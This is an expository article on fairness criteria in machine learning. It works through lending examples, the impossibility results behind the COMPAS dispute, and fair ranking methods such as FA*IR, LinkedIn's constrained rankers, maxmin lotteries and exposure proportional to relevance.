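# Fairness in ranking, recommendation, bandit learning, clustering and dimensionality reduction

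## Fairness criteria in classification and what they assume

Fairness research in machine learning is about how automated predictions and decisions treat different people, and how to find and reduce unjustified differences. Researchers wrote most of the field's criteria for classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. A bank's classifier assesses one applicant at a time and learns from records that already contain the right answer. Much of machine learning is used for other tasks, such as ordering search results, recommending films or jobs, and clustering people into groups that nobody defined beforehand. The criteria need changes before they fit these tasks, and how much they need to change depends on what they assume.

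### One bank, two groups

Most criteria compare protected groups, sets of people who share a trait such as sex or race and whom the criterion should protect. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A 50 of them would repay, in group B only 20; these shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The bank's classifier is decent but imperfect, and its decisions come out like this:

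| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, declined | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, declined | 40 | 76 |

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable outcome at the same rate, regardless of its members' qualifications. The bank fails this criterion because it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. It would pass if it approved 35 people from each group. But the criterion doesn't specify which 35, so the bank could choose carefully in group A and at random in group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that this can happen without ill will, because the bank has little data on one group.

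Equal opportunity considers only qualified people, here those who would repay, and requires that they have the same chance of a loan in both groups. The bank meets this criterion because it lends to 40 of 50 such people in group A and 16 of 20 in group B, a true positive rate of 80% in each. Equalized odds also requires equal chances for those who would default. The bank fails this criterion because it lends to 10 of 50 future defaulters in group A and 4 of 80 in group B, which are false positive rates of 20% and 5%.

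Hardt and colleagues estimated the price of fairness, meaning the profit a lender loses by following such rules, from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected trait. Their hypothetical lender profits from any borrower with a better than 82% chance of not defaulting. With the best cut-offs each rule allows, it kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3%, but black applicants who would not have defaulted then found it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian ones. Equalized odds is expensive because the lender has to classify everybody as poorly as the group it predicts worst. The order of these figures is probably more informative than their size, because they rest on a very broad measure of default, chosen partly to make the differences between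 the criteria visible.

Calibration within groups requires the scores behind the decisions to match the actual repayment rates in each group. Suppose the classifier gave every approved applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying, declined applicants in group A a 0.2 chance and those in group B a 0.05 chance. These scores are calibrated because 80% of approved applicants in each group would repay, as would 10 of the 50 declined in group A and 4 of the 80 declined in group B. The counterpart for yes-or-no decisions is equal predictive value, which means that the same share of approved applicants repays in each group. The bank's decisions meet this criterion too, since that share is 80% in both groups.

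All of these are promises about averages, and they leave any particular applicant with little to appeal to. Individual fairness starts from pairs of people instead. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, assume a distance d(x, y) that records how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and the condition is

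D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. With only two outcomes, D can simply be the difference in the chance of approval. If two applicants lie 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have between 60% and 80%. An ordinary cut-off breaks the condition, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it get 100% and 0%. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies it, so the method looks for the classifier that serves the lender best among those that comply. The hard part is the distance. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they conceded that justifying its availability is among the most challenging aspects of their framework.

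*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) defines fairness without a distance between people. It requires that a less qualified person never be favoured over a more qualified one, so the bank may give x a better chance of a loan than y only if x is more likely to repay. Equal chances are always allowed. This rule can conflict with demographic parity. Suppose that the scores in the example are the true probabilities of repayment and that the bank must approve 35 people from each group. In group B, it runs out of applicants who score 0.8 after 20 loans and gives the other 15 to people who score 0.05, while in group A it turns away 15 people who score 0.8. The bank can then expect about 45 repayments from its 70 loans instead of 56.

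The worst-group criterion minimises the loss of the group that fares worst, rather than making the groups equal. Counting both kinds of wrong decision, the bank errs on 20 people in group A and 8 in group B. It could equalise these numbers by getting 12 more people in group B wrong, which would help nobody. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) shows that equal error rates have this weakness in general, because no group in a worst-group solution has a higher error rate than the common rate of any solution that equalises them. The paper's algorithm repeatedly fits the best model to weighted data, then raises the weight of the groups on which that model did badly. The final system picks at random among all the models fitted along the way. The groups may overlap, and the final system does not need group membership as an input, which matters in credit and insurance, where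 using the trait itself can be illegal.

### Why the error rates and the predictive value cannot all match

The bank has equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, and it fails on false positive rates. No tuning would get it all three. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the reason in one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, V for the predictive value, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Counting the people in the table's four cells gives

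FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × TPR.

If V and TPR are the same in both groups, FPR must rise with p. In the example, it is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Raising group B's rate to 20% would mean lending to 16 of its 80 future defaulters alongside the 16 approved applicants who would repay, and its predictive value would drop to 50%. Equal opportunity and equal predictive value can both hold when base rates differ, as the derivation in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) confirms, but the false positive rates must then differ.

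In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score among the qualified of both groups, and the same average score among the unqualified. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The bank's scores are calibrated, but its future defaulters average 0.32 in group A and about 0.09 in group B. Even approximately, the three conditions can hold together only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

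The result came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups. Both sides were right about the facts but disagreed about which criterion should count. Among the 6,150 Broward County defendants in the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Because these rates differed, the groups' error rates also had to differ in some way wherever a high-risk label was equally predictive for both.

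### Five assumptions

The criteria above share a simple model of a decision, though not every criterion needs every part of it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists some of these parts in its catalogue of the choices people make, often implicitly, before defining fairness.

One assumption is that the bank decides each case separately, so that approving one applicant takes nothing from another. Even in lending this is not quite true. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a family in which refusing one member a loan affects whether another can repay. The comparison of 70 loans above also fits the assumption poorly, because the number of loans was fixed and approving one applicant meant refusing another. One of Ferrara's (2026) central criticisms of the field, in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic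 Fairness*, is that it treats people as isolated data points when many systems compare, order or connect them.

The criteria also assume the outcome is yes or no. Lenders also set amounts, interest rates and terms, and a refusal harms some applicants more than others; someone who wanted the money for a degree loses more than someone who wanted a holiday home. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes most methods for reducing bias as still limited to exactly two classes.

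Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive value all require a true label, such as whether a borrower would repay, that the bank can eventually check. Demographic parity doesn't need one, and individual fairness relies on the distance between individuals instead. Labels can be wrong in ways that differ by group. Immigrant communities, for example, have historically done more of their borrowing informally, so bank records may understate how reliably their members repay. If the labels are wrong, a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity according to the recorded data while denying loans to qualified people in one group.

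These criteria also assume that the data do not depend on earlier decisions. But a bank sees repayment only on loans it made. In the example, it would observe 56 repayments out of 70 and could confirm that its predictive values are equal, but its records would not show the 14 people it wrongly declined. It therefore could not compute the true positive rates or check equal opportunity. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A bank can extrapolate from the people it approved or assume that its past refusals were correct, but Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold.

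Finally, the criteria protect only one party. They cover how the applicants fare, while the bank's interests enter only as profit to be maximised within the rules. That seems reasonable for a bank, but it is harder to defend when the other party is people with their own claim to fair treatment, such as drivers on a ride-hailing platform or musicians on a streaming service.

### Settings where the assumptions fail

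In March 2018 about 50 experts from universities, industry and government met in Philadelphia to discuss the theory of fairness in machine learning. Chouldechova and Roth summarised the discussion in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. They wrote that, with a few exceptions, work so far had dealt with classifying a fixed batch of cases, and that the literature outside classification was "relatively sparse". They gave no count, so this is a judgement, though they were well placed to make it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's datasets, still found that classification was the most common task by a wide margin. Five other settings have since developed their own literature, and each departs from the bank example in a different way.

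Ranking puts candidates in order, such as job applicants for a recruiter or web pages for a query. One candidate can move up only if another moves down, so the system cannot decide cases separately. Each candidate receives a position instead of the yes or no that the bank gave, and each position brings some exposure (the attention a candidate can expect there).

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a large stock of songs, flats or job adverts. Its choices affect both users and providers, the people or firms that offer the items, and what is good for one group may be bad for the other. Its data also depend on its past choices, because users can click only on what it showed them.

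A bandit algorithm chooses one of several options, called arms, in each round and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Its data therefore depend on its earlier choices, and it has to explore by trying arms that look worse in order to learn about them. Regret is the reward it loses along the way. Chouldechova and Roth count lending as a bandit problem, which suggests that classification doesn't fully describe the bank's decisions either.

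Clustering groups people or things by similarity, without examples of a correct grouping. Equal opportunity can't be applied directly because there are no true labels to identify who is qualified. There is often no favorable or unfavorable decision either, since one cluster need not be better to belong to than another. A person's cluster also depends on everyone else's data. A common fairness criterion, balance, requires each cluster to contain the protected groups in roughly the same proportions as the population.

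Dimensionality reduction compresses many measurements of each person into a few numbers that keep as much of the original information as possible. It involves no decisions about individuals and needs no labels, and the same compression applies to everyone. It can still describe one group much less accurately than another. The worst-group criterion is probably easier to apply here than the others, because it requires only a loss for each group.

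## Minimum shares for a group in every part of a ranking

Under demographic parity, a bank approves the same share of applicants from each group. Similarly, a recruiter who reads only the first ten names in a ranking has in effect approved those ten candidates for further consideration. Whoever builds the ranking rarely knows where readers will stop, so the natural way to apply demographic parity to rankings is to require that each group have its share of the first k places, for every k.

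A group's share can change a lot with depth in the ranking. Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, collected the top 40 profiles for 54 searches on XING, a jobs site used mostly in German-speaking countries. In the search for economists, women held 27% of the first 40 places but only one of the first ten. They picked this search because the difference was clear, so it is evidence that such gaps occur but little evidence of how common they are.

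### Eight applicants

*Fairness in Ranking, Part I*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, gives the example of a university that has eight applicants and will interview the top four in order.

| Applicant | b | c | d | e | f | k | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | M | M | F | M | F | F | M | F |
| Score | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Ranking by score puts b, c, d and e in the top four, with a total score of 47 and one woman. Half the applicants are women, so a proportional top four needs two. Replacing e with f adds the second woman with the smallest loss in total score, from 47 to 45.

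That is enough if the university interviews all four. If it stops after two, it sees only men. Requiring proportional representation in every prefix, up to rounding, also moves d ahead of c, so the order becomes b, d, c, f. The total is still 45, because a plain sum ignores order. A discounted sum gives less weight to lower places. With a common discount, which divides the score at place i by log₂(i + 1), the three rankings total 31.4, 30.5 and 30.4. Nearly all the loss comes from replacing e, and very little from extending the rule to every prefix.

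### Allowing for chance

Exact proportions at every depth are a strict demand, since even a process that treats both groups fairly will produce some lopsided prefixes by luck. The FA\*IR algorithm makes room for this with a statistical test. Its user supplies a target share p for the protected group and a significance level α. The benchmark is a series of weighted coin tosses, in which each place goes to the best remaining protected candidate with probability p, and otherwise to the best remaining candidate from outside the group. A prefix of length k with x protected candidates fails if

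F(x; k, p) ≤ α,

where F is the binomial probability of getting x or fewer in k tosses.

Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Three places without a protected candidate pass, because coin tosses would produce this 12.5% of the time. Four such places fail, at 6.25%, so the top four must include at least one. One protected candidate is still enough in the top six (10.9%) but not in the top seven (6.25%), which need two. The same calculation gives every minimum:

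| First k places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| p = 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

This is a good deal more lenient than proportionality. The university's original top four, with its single woman, would pass.

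Testing every prefix gives a fair ranking many chances to fail. Under the table for p = 0.5, a ranking made by fair coin tosses has a 6% chance of failing at the fourth place and a 13% chance of failing somewhere in the first nine. The algorithm therefore uses a stricter significance level for each test, chosen so that a fair ranking has probability α of failing anywhere in the list. For p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that level is 0.0207 in a list of 100 and 0.0096 in a list of 1,000. In the list of 100, the first protected candidate must then appear by place six instead of place four, and the whole list must include at least 40 protected candidates.

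The original correction didn't work for very short lists with a low target. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*, replaced it with an exact calculation of the failure probability. They also noticed that many significance levels produce the same table of minimums. A list of a given length has only finitely many such tables, so a program can search them for the one whose failure probability is closest to α.

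To build the ranking, the algorithm sorts each group by score and fills the places from the top. If the table requires another protected candidate at the next place, the algorithm takes the best one left. Otherwise, it takes the best candidate left in either group. Each group stays in score order, so a ranker cannot meet the target by picking protected candidates at random. Zehlike and colleagues measure a person's loss by the gap between their score and the lowest score ranked above them. They prove that, among rankings that keep each group in score order and pass every test, theirs minimizes the largest loss, first for people left off the list and then for people on it.

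Their experiments compare the result with a ranking by score alone. Quality here is the discounted sum of scores, as a percentage of its maximum. The last column gives the most places lost by anyone on the list.

| Data and protected group | Target | Share by score alone | Share under FA\*IR | Quality kept | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, top 1,000, African American | 50% | 25% | 46% | 98.6% | 319 |
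| German credit, top 100, under 35 | 60% | 24% | 50% | 99.1% | 30 |
| German credit, top 100, under 25 | 20% | 9% | 15% | 99.8% | 7 |
| SAT scores, top 1,500, women | 60% | 49% | 57% | 99.96% | 365 |

The quality figures are less reassuring than they look because the discount gives most of the weight to the top few places, which hardly change. A loss of 1.4% on the COMPAS data is compatible with somebody dropping 319 places out of 1,000. The figures are also calculated as if the original scores were correct, which supporters of a minimum share often dispute.

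The paper mainly compares its method with an older one that adjusts the protected group's scores until both groups have the same distribution. On the COMPAS data, the older method kept 97.8% of the ranking quality, and the worst-treated person lost 393 places. Some of the difference between the methods probably reflects the higher share of African Americans in the older method's ranking, 51% against 46%. On the SAT data, the older method did better, and the worst-treated person lost 241 places.

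The 46% points to a weakness in the test. Fair coin tosses would give around 50%, and 46% or less in about one in a hundred lists of 1,000. But an algorithm that adds protected candidates only when the table requires it will stay at the minimum the test allows whenever the scores favour the other group. The margin meant to allow for chance then keeps the protected group's share consistently below the target.

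### Fixed bounds

The alternative is to leave out the test and state the numbers directly. In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) let the user set a lower bound L and an upper bound U for every group g and every prefix length k:

L(k, g) ≤ members of g in the first k places ≤ U(k, g).

The task is to find the most valuable ranking that stays within the bounds. FA\*IR's table of minimums is one possible choice of L. If nobody belongs to more than one group and there are only upper bounds, an algorithm can solve this by filling each place with the best candidate whose group has not reached its limit. This also works for minimums when there are two groups, since a minimum for women is a maximum for men. Three or more groups with both kinds of bounds require a slower but still efficient algorithm.

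*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a method that LinkedIn's engineers designed to run on live searches. It sets a minimum and a maximum from a target share p for each group: the first k places must include at least pk members of the group, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. For a target of one half, exactly five of the first ten must come from the group, whereas FA\*IR's uncorrected table requires at least three. The engineers preferred their method partly because a plain proportion is simpler to explain than a significance test.

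Their simplest algorithm, DetGreedy, checks at each place whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it picks the highest scorer from those groups. Otherwise, it picks the highest scorer from any group still under its maximum. With two or three groups this always meets the minimums, because failure would require two groups whose shares add up to more than 100%. With four groups it can fail. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two small groups have the best candidates. The small groups take the first two places, so both large groups need the third place to meet their minimums, and only one can have it.

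A second algorithm, DetConstSort, avoids this by taking later minimums into account. It goes down the list and, whenever a group's minimum rises, puts that group's next candidate in the first empty place. It then moves that candidate up past others with lower scores, as long as none of them drops below the last place that still satisfies their own group's minimum. Geyik and colleagues prove that DetConstSort always meets the minimums.

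They also compared the algorithms on random scores with two to ten groups. DetGreedy kept the most ranking quality, but it missed the minimum shares more often as the number of groups grew. LinkedIn chose it to enforce minimum shares by gender in its recruiter search, where three gender values are enough, and field-tested it in 2018 before adopting it worldwide.

### Whose share counts

None of these algorithms determines what the target should be, and the fairness criterion that the ranking meets depends on the target. Suppose a jobs site has 600 male and 400 female members, and 70 of the men and 30 of the women match a recruiter's search. The site shows 20 of these 100 matches.

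If the target is the share of women among all members, the list has 12 men and 8 women. That is 2% of each group, so the list satisfies demographic parity. But a woman who matches the search has a 27% chance of appearing, while a man who matches has a 17% chance. If the target is the share of women among those who match, the list has 14 men and 6 women, and everyone who matches has a 20% chance. Geyik and colleagues describe the second target, which LinkedIn uses, as equal opportunity, where "qualified" means meeting the recruiter's criteria.

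The mapping is rough, as the paper acknowledges. A match with a search is a weak stand-in for a true label, because it only shows that a profile contains what the recruiter asked for. If women describe the same experience in different words, or if the criteria exclude them for no good reason, the target for women will be too low, and a ranking that meets it will still look fair.

This approach leaves the hardest question, what the target should be, to somebody else. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge this. An algorithm can't tell whether a group ranks low for good reasons, so they expect the target to come from law or a voluntary commitment. Their examples are a goal of 12% for workers with disabilities in American federal agencies and Spain's requirement that women make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts. One advantage of an explicit target is that people can see it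 and argue about it. But few searches come with a legal figure, and a goal for the whole federal workforce is little help in choosing the right share for a search for tax lawyers. In the jobs example, moving from one defensible target to the other changes the number of women in a list of 20 by two, which probably matters more than the choice between DetGreedy and DetConstSort.

### Who pays within a group

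A minimum share guarantees a group places in the ranking but does not specify which individuals gain or lose. The women who gain from a minimum for women are mostly those who scored just too low to get in without it, and they displace particular men. Celis and colleagues concede that two items of equal value can end up with very different chances of being shown. They accept this for web pages but say that ranking people may need further thought.

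*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) proposes a lottery to spread the burden of meeting these minimum shares. Its example has four men and four women, and the men rank first, second, fourth and fifth by score. From third place on, at least half of each prefix, rounded down, must come from each sex. The best single ranking leaves the top two men in place and moves the fourth candidate down one place and the fifth down two. The fifth could reasonably object, since other valid rankings treat him better.

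The lottery draws one of four valid rankings, which put the men in these places (with a slip in the printed example corrected):

| Probability | First by score | Second | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 3/16 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Average place | 1.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 |

Every man now loses three quarters of a place on average, and every ranking the lottery can produce still satisfies the group rule. A lottery is maxmin-fair if nobody's expected position can improve without harming somebody who is no better off. This applies a worst-group criterion to individuals. To find such a lottery, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to the people who fare worst, computes the best valid ranking under those weights and adds it to the lottery. Within each group, a higher scorer never has a worse expected position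 than a lower scorer.

García-Soriano and Bonchi tested the method on the top 1,000 men and top 1,000 women in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, where only four women were in the top 100. When they required roughly 30% women in every prefix, the worst-off person lost 358 places in the best single ranking and 186 on average under the lottery. The discounted sum of scores was about 0.9% lower. Among 1,000 applicants to American law schools, whose scores differed much less by sex, the lottery reduced the worst loss from 10 places to 5.5.

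The lottery seems a good answer when the same search runs many times, because the draws even out. It is weaker for a single admissions round, where people get a fair chance but only one result. It can also make the worst outcome worse. In the small example, nobody loses more than two places in the best single ranking, but under the lottery the candidate who came second by score drops three places in 7 of 16 draws. The lottery approach also treats every place lost from the original order as a harm. If the minimum share was set because the scores understate women's ability, some of the 358 places were never deserved.

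### People in several groups

All the guarantees so far assume that each person belongs to one group. But people have a sex, a race and an age, and separate bounds for each can conflict. Choosing one older Black woman counts toward three limits at once and may rule out three other people who could all have been chosen together. Celis and colleagues show that when candidates can each have three protected properties, even deciding whether a valid ranking exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. They left the case of two properties open.

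Accepting an approximate solution doesn't help much in the worst case. With three properties and plenty of suitable candidates for every place, the fast algorithm guarantees only a fifth of the best possible value, and it may exceed each upper bound by a factor of two. Doubling a bound of half the places removes the limit. But the hard cases arise only when there are many different combinations of properties. Two sexes and three races make only six combinations, which an exact algorithm can handle for a first page of ten results.

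A more troubling difficulty is that minimum shares can lead to a group's best members being passed over, even when the computation is easy. In an example from the survey by Zehlike and colleagues, four people are chosen from twelve applicants, with at least two of each sex and one of each of three races. The highest-scoring valid choice has a total of 53. It includes the best and second-best White men but passes over the best woman, the best Black applicant and the best Asian applicants. Skipping a group's best member lowers the total less when that group's scores are lower overall. A choice with a total of 52 includes the best man, the best woman and the best Black applicant, though it still skips the best Asian applicants. Zehlike and colleagues constructed the example to show this problem, so the one-point difference shouldn't be taken as typical.

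Separate minimums can also miss a combination entirely. Two White women and two Black men satisfy a rule of half women and half Black people but include no Black women. Geyik and colleagues suggest treating each combination as its own group. Nobody then belongs to two groups, and DetConstSort can meet every minimum. But the shares become small, and small shares round down to zero at the top of the ranking, where readers look most. With six equal combinations, no minimum applies before the sixth place. FA\*IR is looser still. For a group with a 10% target, its uncorrected test accepts 21 places in a row without a member.

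Lotteries could in principle give a small group an occasional place at the top. But García-Soriano and Bonchi prove their efficiency result only for groups that don't overlap, and their method repeatedly finds the best valid ranking, a step that becomes hard when groups overlap. These methods also don't settle which combinations should have their own minimum, or what share of the first five places would be fair for a group that makes up 2% of the candidates.

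## Exposure in proportion to merit

Minimum shares are based on the number of members of each group in a prefix. They don't account for how much more attention the first place gets than the tenth, or for how well each candidate suits the search. Other criteria account for both and require exposure to be proportional to merit. Merit here usually means relevance, the probability that the searcher finds a candidate suitable. Most of this work treats relevance as known, though in practice it is an estimate.

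### What a place is worth

Each place j in a ranking has a weight v(j), ideally the share of users who look at it. A candidate's exposure is the weight of their place, averaged over all the rankings the system might show:

Exposure(i) = Σ P(i, j) × v(j), summed over all places j,

where P(i, j) is the probability that candidate i lands in place j.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men first. Under the common formula that gives position j an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + j), the six positions receive 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less (the paper's text gives 30%). The women's average relevance is only 4% lower.

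These logarithmic weights are a convention from search evaluation, and the size of the gap depends on them. Another common model assumes that a user who looks at one place goes on to the next with a fixed probability γ. The women's exposure is then γ³ times the men's, which is 27% less for γ = 0.9 and 88% less for γ = 0.5. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, use γ = 0.5, with no weight after the fifth place, and say that this closely matches earlier observations of users. The logarithmic weights may therefore understate the gap. A platform can estimate its own weights by experiment.

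### A lottery over rankings

No single ranking can give applicants of nearly equal merit nearly equal exposure, because one of them has to come first. Singh and Joachims therefore choose a probability distribution over rankings. Six applicants can be ranked in 720 orders, but exposure depends only on the 36 probabilities P(i, j) that applicant i is placed in position j, so the method works with those.

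It looks for the probabilities that maximise the expected quality of the ranking, Σ u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j), where u(i) is the relevance of candidate i. Each candidate's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each place's. A fairness constraint comes on top. All of this is linear in the probabilities, so it forms a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The paper works out three possible constraints:

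| Constraint | What must be equal for both groups |
|---|---|
| Equal exposure | Average exposure |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | Average exposure ÷ average relevance |
| Clicks proportional to relevance | Average clicks ÷ average relevance |

A candidate's expected clicks are their exposure times their relevance.

The last step turns the probabilities into rankings that a site can show. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any such table of probabilities for N candidates is a weighted mix of at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings. The system draws one of these rankings with probability equal to its weight. In the example, two rankings are enough. Both alternate between men and women, with the best of each sex first, but one starts with a man and the other with a woman. Drawing each half the time gives equal exposure. For exposure proportional to relevance, the system draws the one that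 starts with a man 57% of the time.

| Rule | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | Exposure of best and third man | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 2.581 |
| Equal for groups | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 and 0.37 | 2.570 |
| Proportional for groups | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.84 and 0.37 | 2.571 |
| Proportional for individuals | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 and 0.55 | 2.562 |

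Singh and Joachims report that equal exposure lowers quality from 3.8193 to 3.8031, the same 0.4% loss. Their figures are higher, which is consistent with using natural logarithms and slightly higher relevances.

The loss is small because all six applicants are nearly equally relevant. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and the men's 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, equal exposure would lead to the same coin toss, since it ignores relevance. Roughly every second result would then be poor, and quality would fall by 21%. On 25 news articles from two sources, the proportional constraint reduced quality very little, because the ordinary ranking nearly met it. The constraint on clicks reduced it more, and equal exposure reduced it the most.

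A rule for groups leaves large gaps in exposure within each group. Under the coin toss, the most relevant man gets more than twice the exposure of the third man, whose relevance is only 0.02 lower, which is the kind of gap the method was meant to remove. Singh and Joachims point out that one can treat each person as a group of one, which raises the loss to 0.7% in this example. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) note in *Fairness in Ranking* that averages can also hurt strong candidates, because someone who scores high in a group whose other members score badly may move down the list.

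Singh and Joachims call their constraint on clicks "disparate impact". Zehlike and colleagues find the label misleading. They write that in law, disparate impact concerns departures from equal outcome rates, regardless of measured merit, because the measurements may be biased. They would group the constraint with those that make exposure proportional to relevance. They seem right about the name, but their classification is doubtful, because clicks already depend on relevance and dividing by relevance removes it. If everyone within each group is equally relevant, the constraint requires equal exposure for both groups. In the example of the six applicants, an almost perfectly fair coin satisfies it.

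### Keeping accounts over many rankings

Biega and colleagues reached a similar idea independently, but they apply it to individuals and replace the lottery with a running account. Equity of attention requires that, over a series of rankings, each person's total attention be proportional to their total relevance. Their measure of unfairness scales attention and relevance to the same total and adds up the gaps between them:

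unfairness = Σ |A(i) − R(i)|,

where A(i) is the attention that person i has received so far and R(i) is the relevance they have accumulated.

Suppose a ride-hailing app shows each rider one driver, and two drivers have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. The first rider gets the better driver, who is then 0.4 ahead of what he deserves, while the other is 0.4 behind. Sending the second rider to the other driver reduces both gaps to 0.2. After five riders, the better driver has had three and the other two, so both gaps are zero. For each new ranking, the algorithm picks the order that leaves the lowest total unfairness, as long as the ranking keeps at least a fraction θ of its original quality. Singh and Joachims instead fix fairness and maximise quality.

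The main experiments used Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, with 1,728 to 4,529 listings per city, and treated guests' ratings as relevance. Each ran for about 20,000 rankings. When only the first place drew attention, sorting by rating made unfairness grow by the same amount with every ranking. Without a limit on quality loss, the algorithm stopped this growth, and when the same ranking repeated, it brought unfairness close to zero about once per cycle through the listings. Stricter quality limits left more unfairness. On artificial data where relevance fell off exponentially, the algorithm could not change anything if it had to keep at least half the quality.

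The Airbnb results probably understate how much ranking quality is usually lost to achieve equity. Guests' ratings cluster near the top with many ties, and swapping tied listings doesn't lower ranking quality. Ratings are also a poor guide to whether a flat suits a particular trip. Exposure also takes time to become proportional to merit. In a test on about 20,000 searches of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, each author appeared in so few rankings that it took longer to make up for earlier underexposure.

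In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) warn that a system that balances exposure across different searches may make up for an item's low exposure by showing it in searches where it doesn't belong. They therefore assess each search separately. Their principle is that items equally relevant to a search should have the same expected exposure. The benchmark is an ideal ranker that always puts relevant items above irrelevant ones and shuffles equally relevant items.

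With three relevant documents and γ = 0.5, the first three places receive exposure of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so each document's expected exposure should be 0.58. A fixed ranking has a squared error of 0.29, summed over the three documents, while shuffling them randomly reduces the error to zero without lowering ranking quality. The error splits into a part that measures how unequal exposure is and a part that measures how much of it goes to relevant items. In experiments with rankers that added varying amounts of randomness, Diaz and colleagues found a trade-off between the two. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) extends the calculation to every pair of user and item on a platform.

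The principle applies only to applicants with the same relevance grade, so its effect depends heavily on how relevance is graded. If each of the six applicants has a different grade, the benchmark is the original order, and the women keep their 45% disadvantage. If relevances from 0.75 to 0.80 form one grade, all six should have an expected exposure of 0.55. Proportional exposure avoids this abrupt change between gradings.

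### Why in proportion?

The argument for proportional exposure has four premises:

1. Attention is scarce, and people's income and opportunities depend on it.
2. Sorting by relevance turns small differences in merit into large differences in attention.
3. Relevance measures how much attention somebody deserves.
4. People should receive a scarce good in proportion to what they deserve.

The fourth is a norm that economists and psychologists call equity. Biega and colleagues state explicitly that applying it to rankings is a normative claim. They need a norm this strong because sorting by relevance already satisfies the rule of Joseph and colleagues, which forbids favouring a less qualified person.

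The second premise is clearly true in the example, but it supports any rule that treats similar people similarly, as Dwork and colleagues require, and not only proportionality. Exposure in proportion to the square of average relevance would give the men 8% more than the women instead of 4%, which would still remove most of the original gap. Equal exposure would remove all of it. Biega and colleagues themselves prefer equal attention when the relevance scores may be biased, or when a website lists the candidates in an election.

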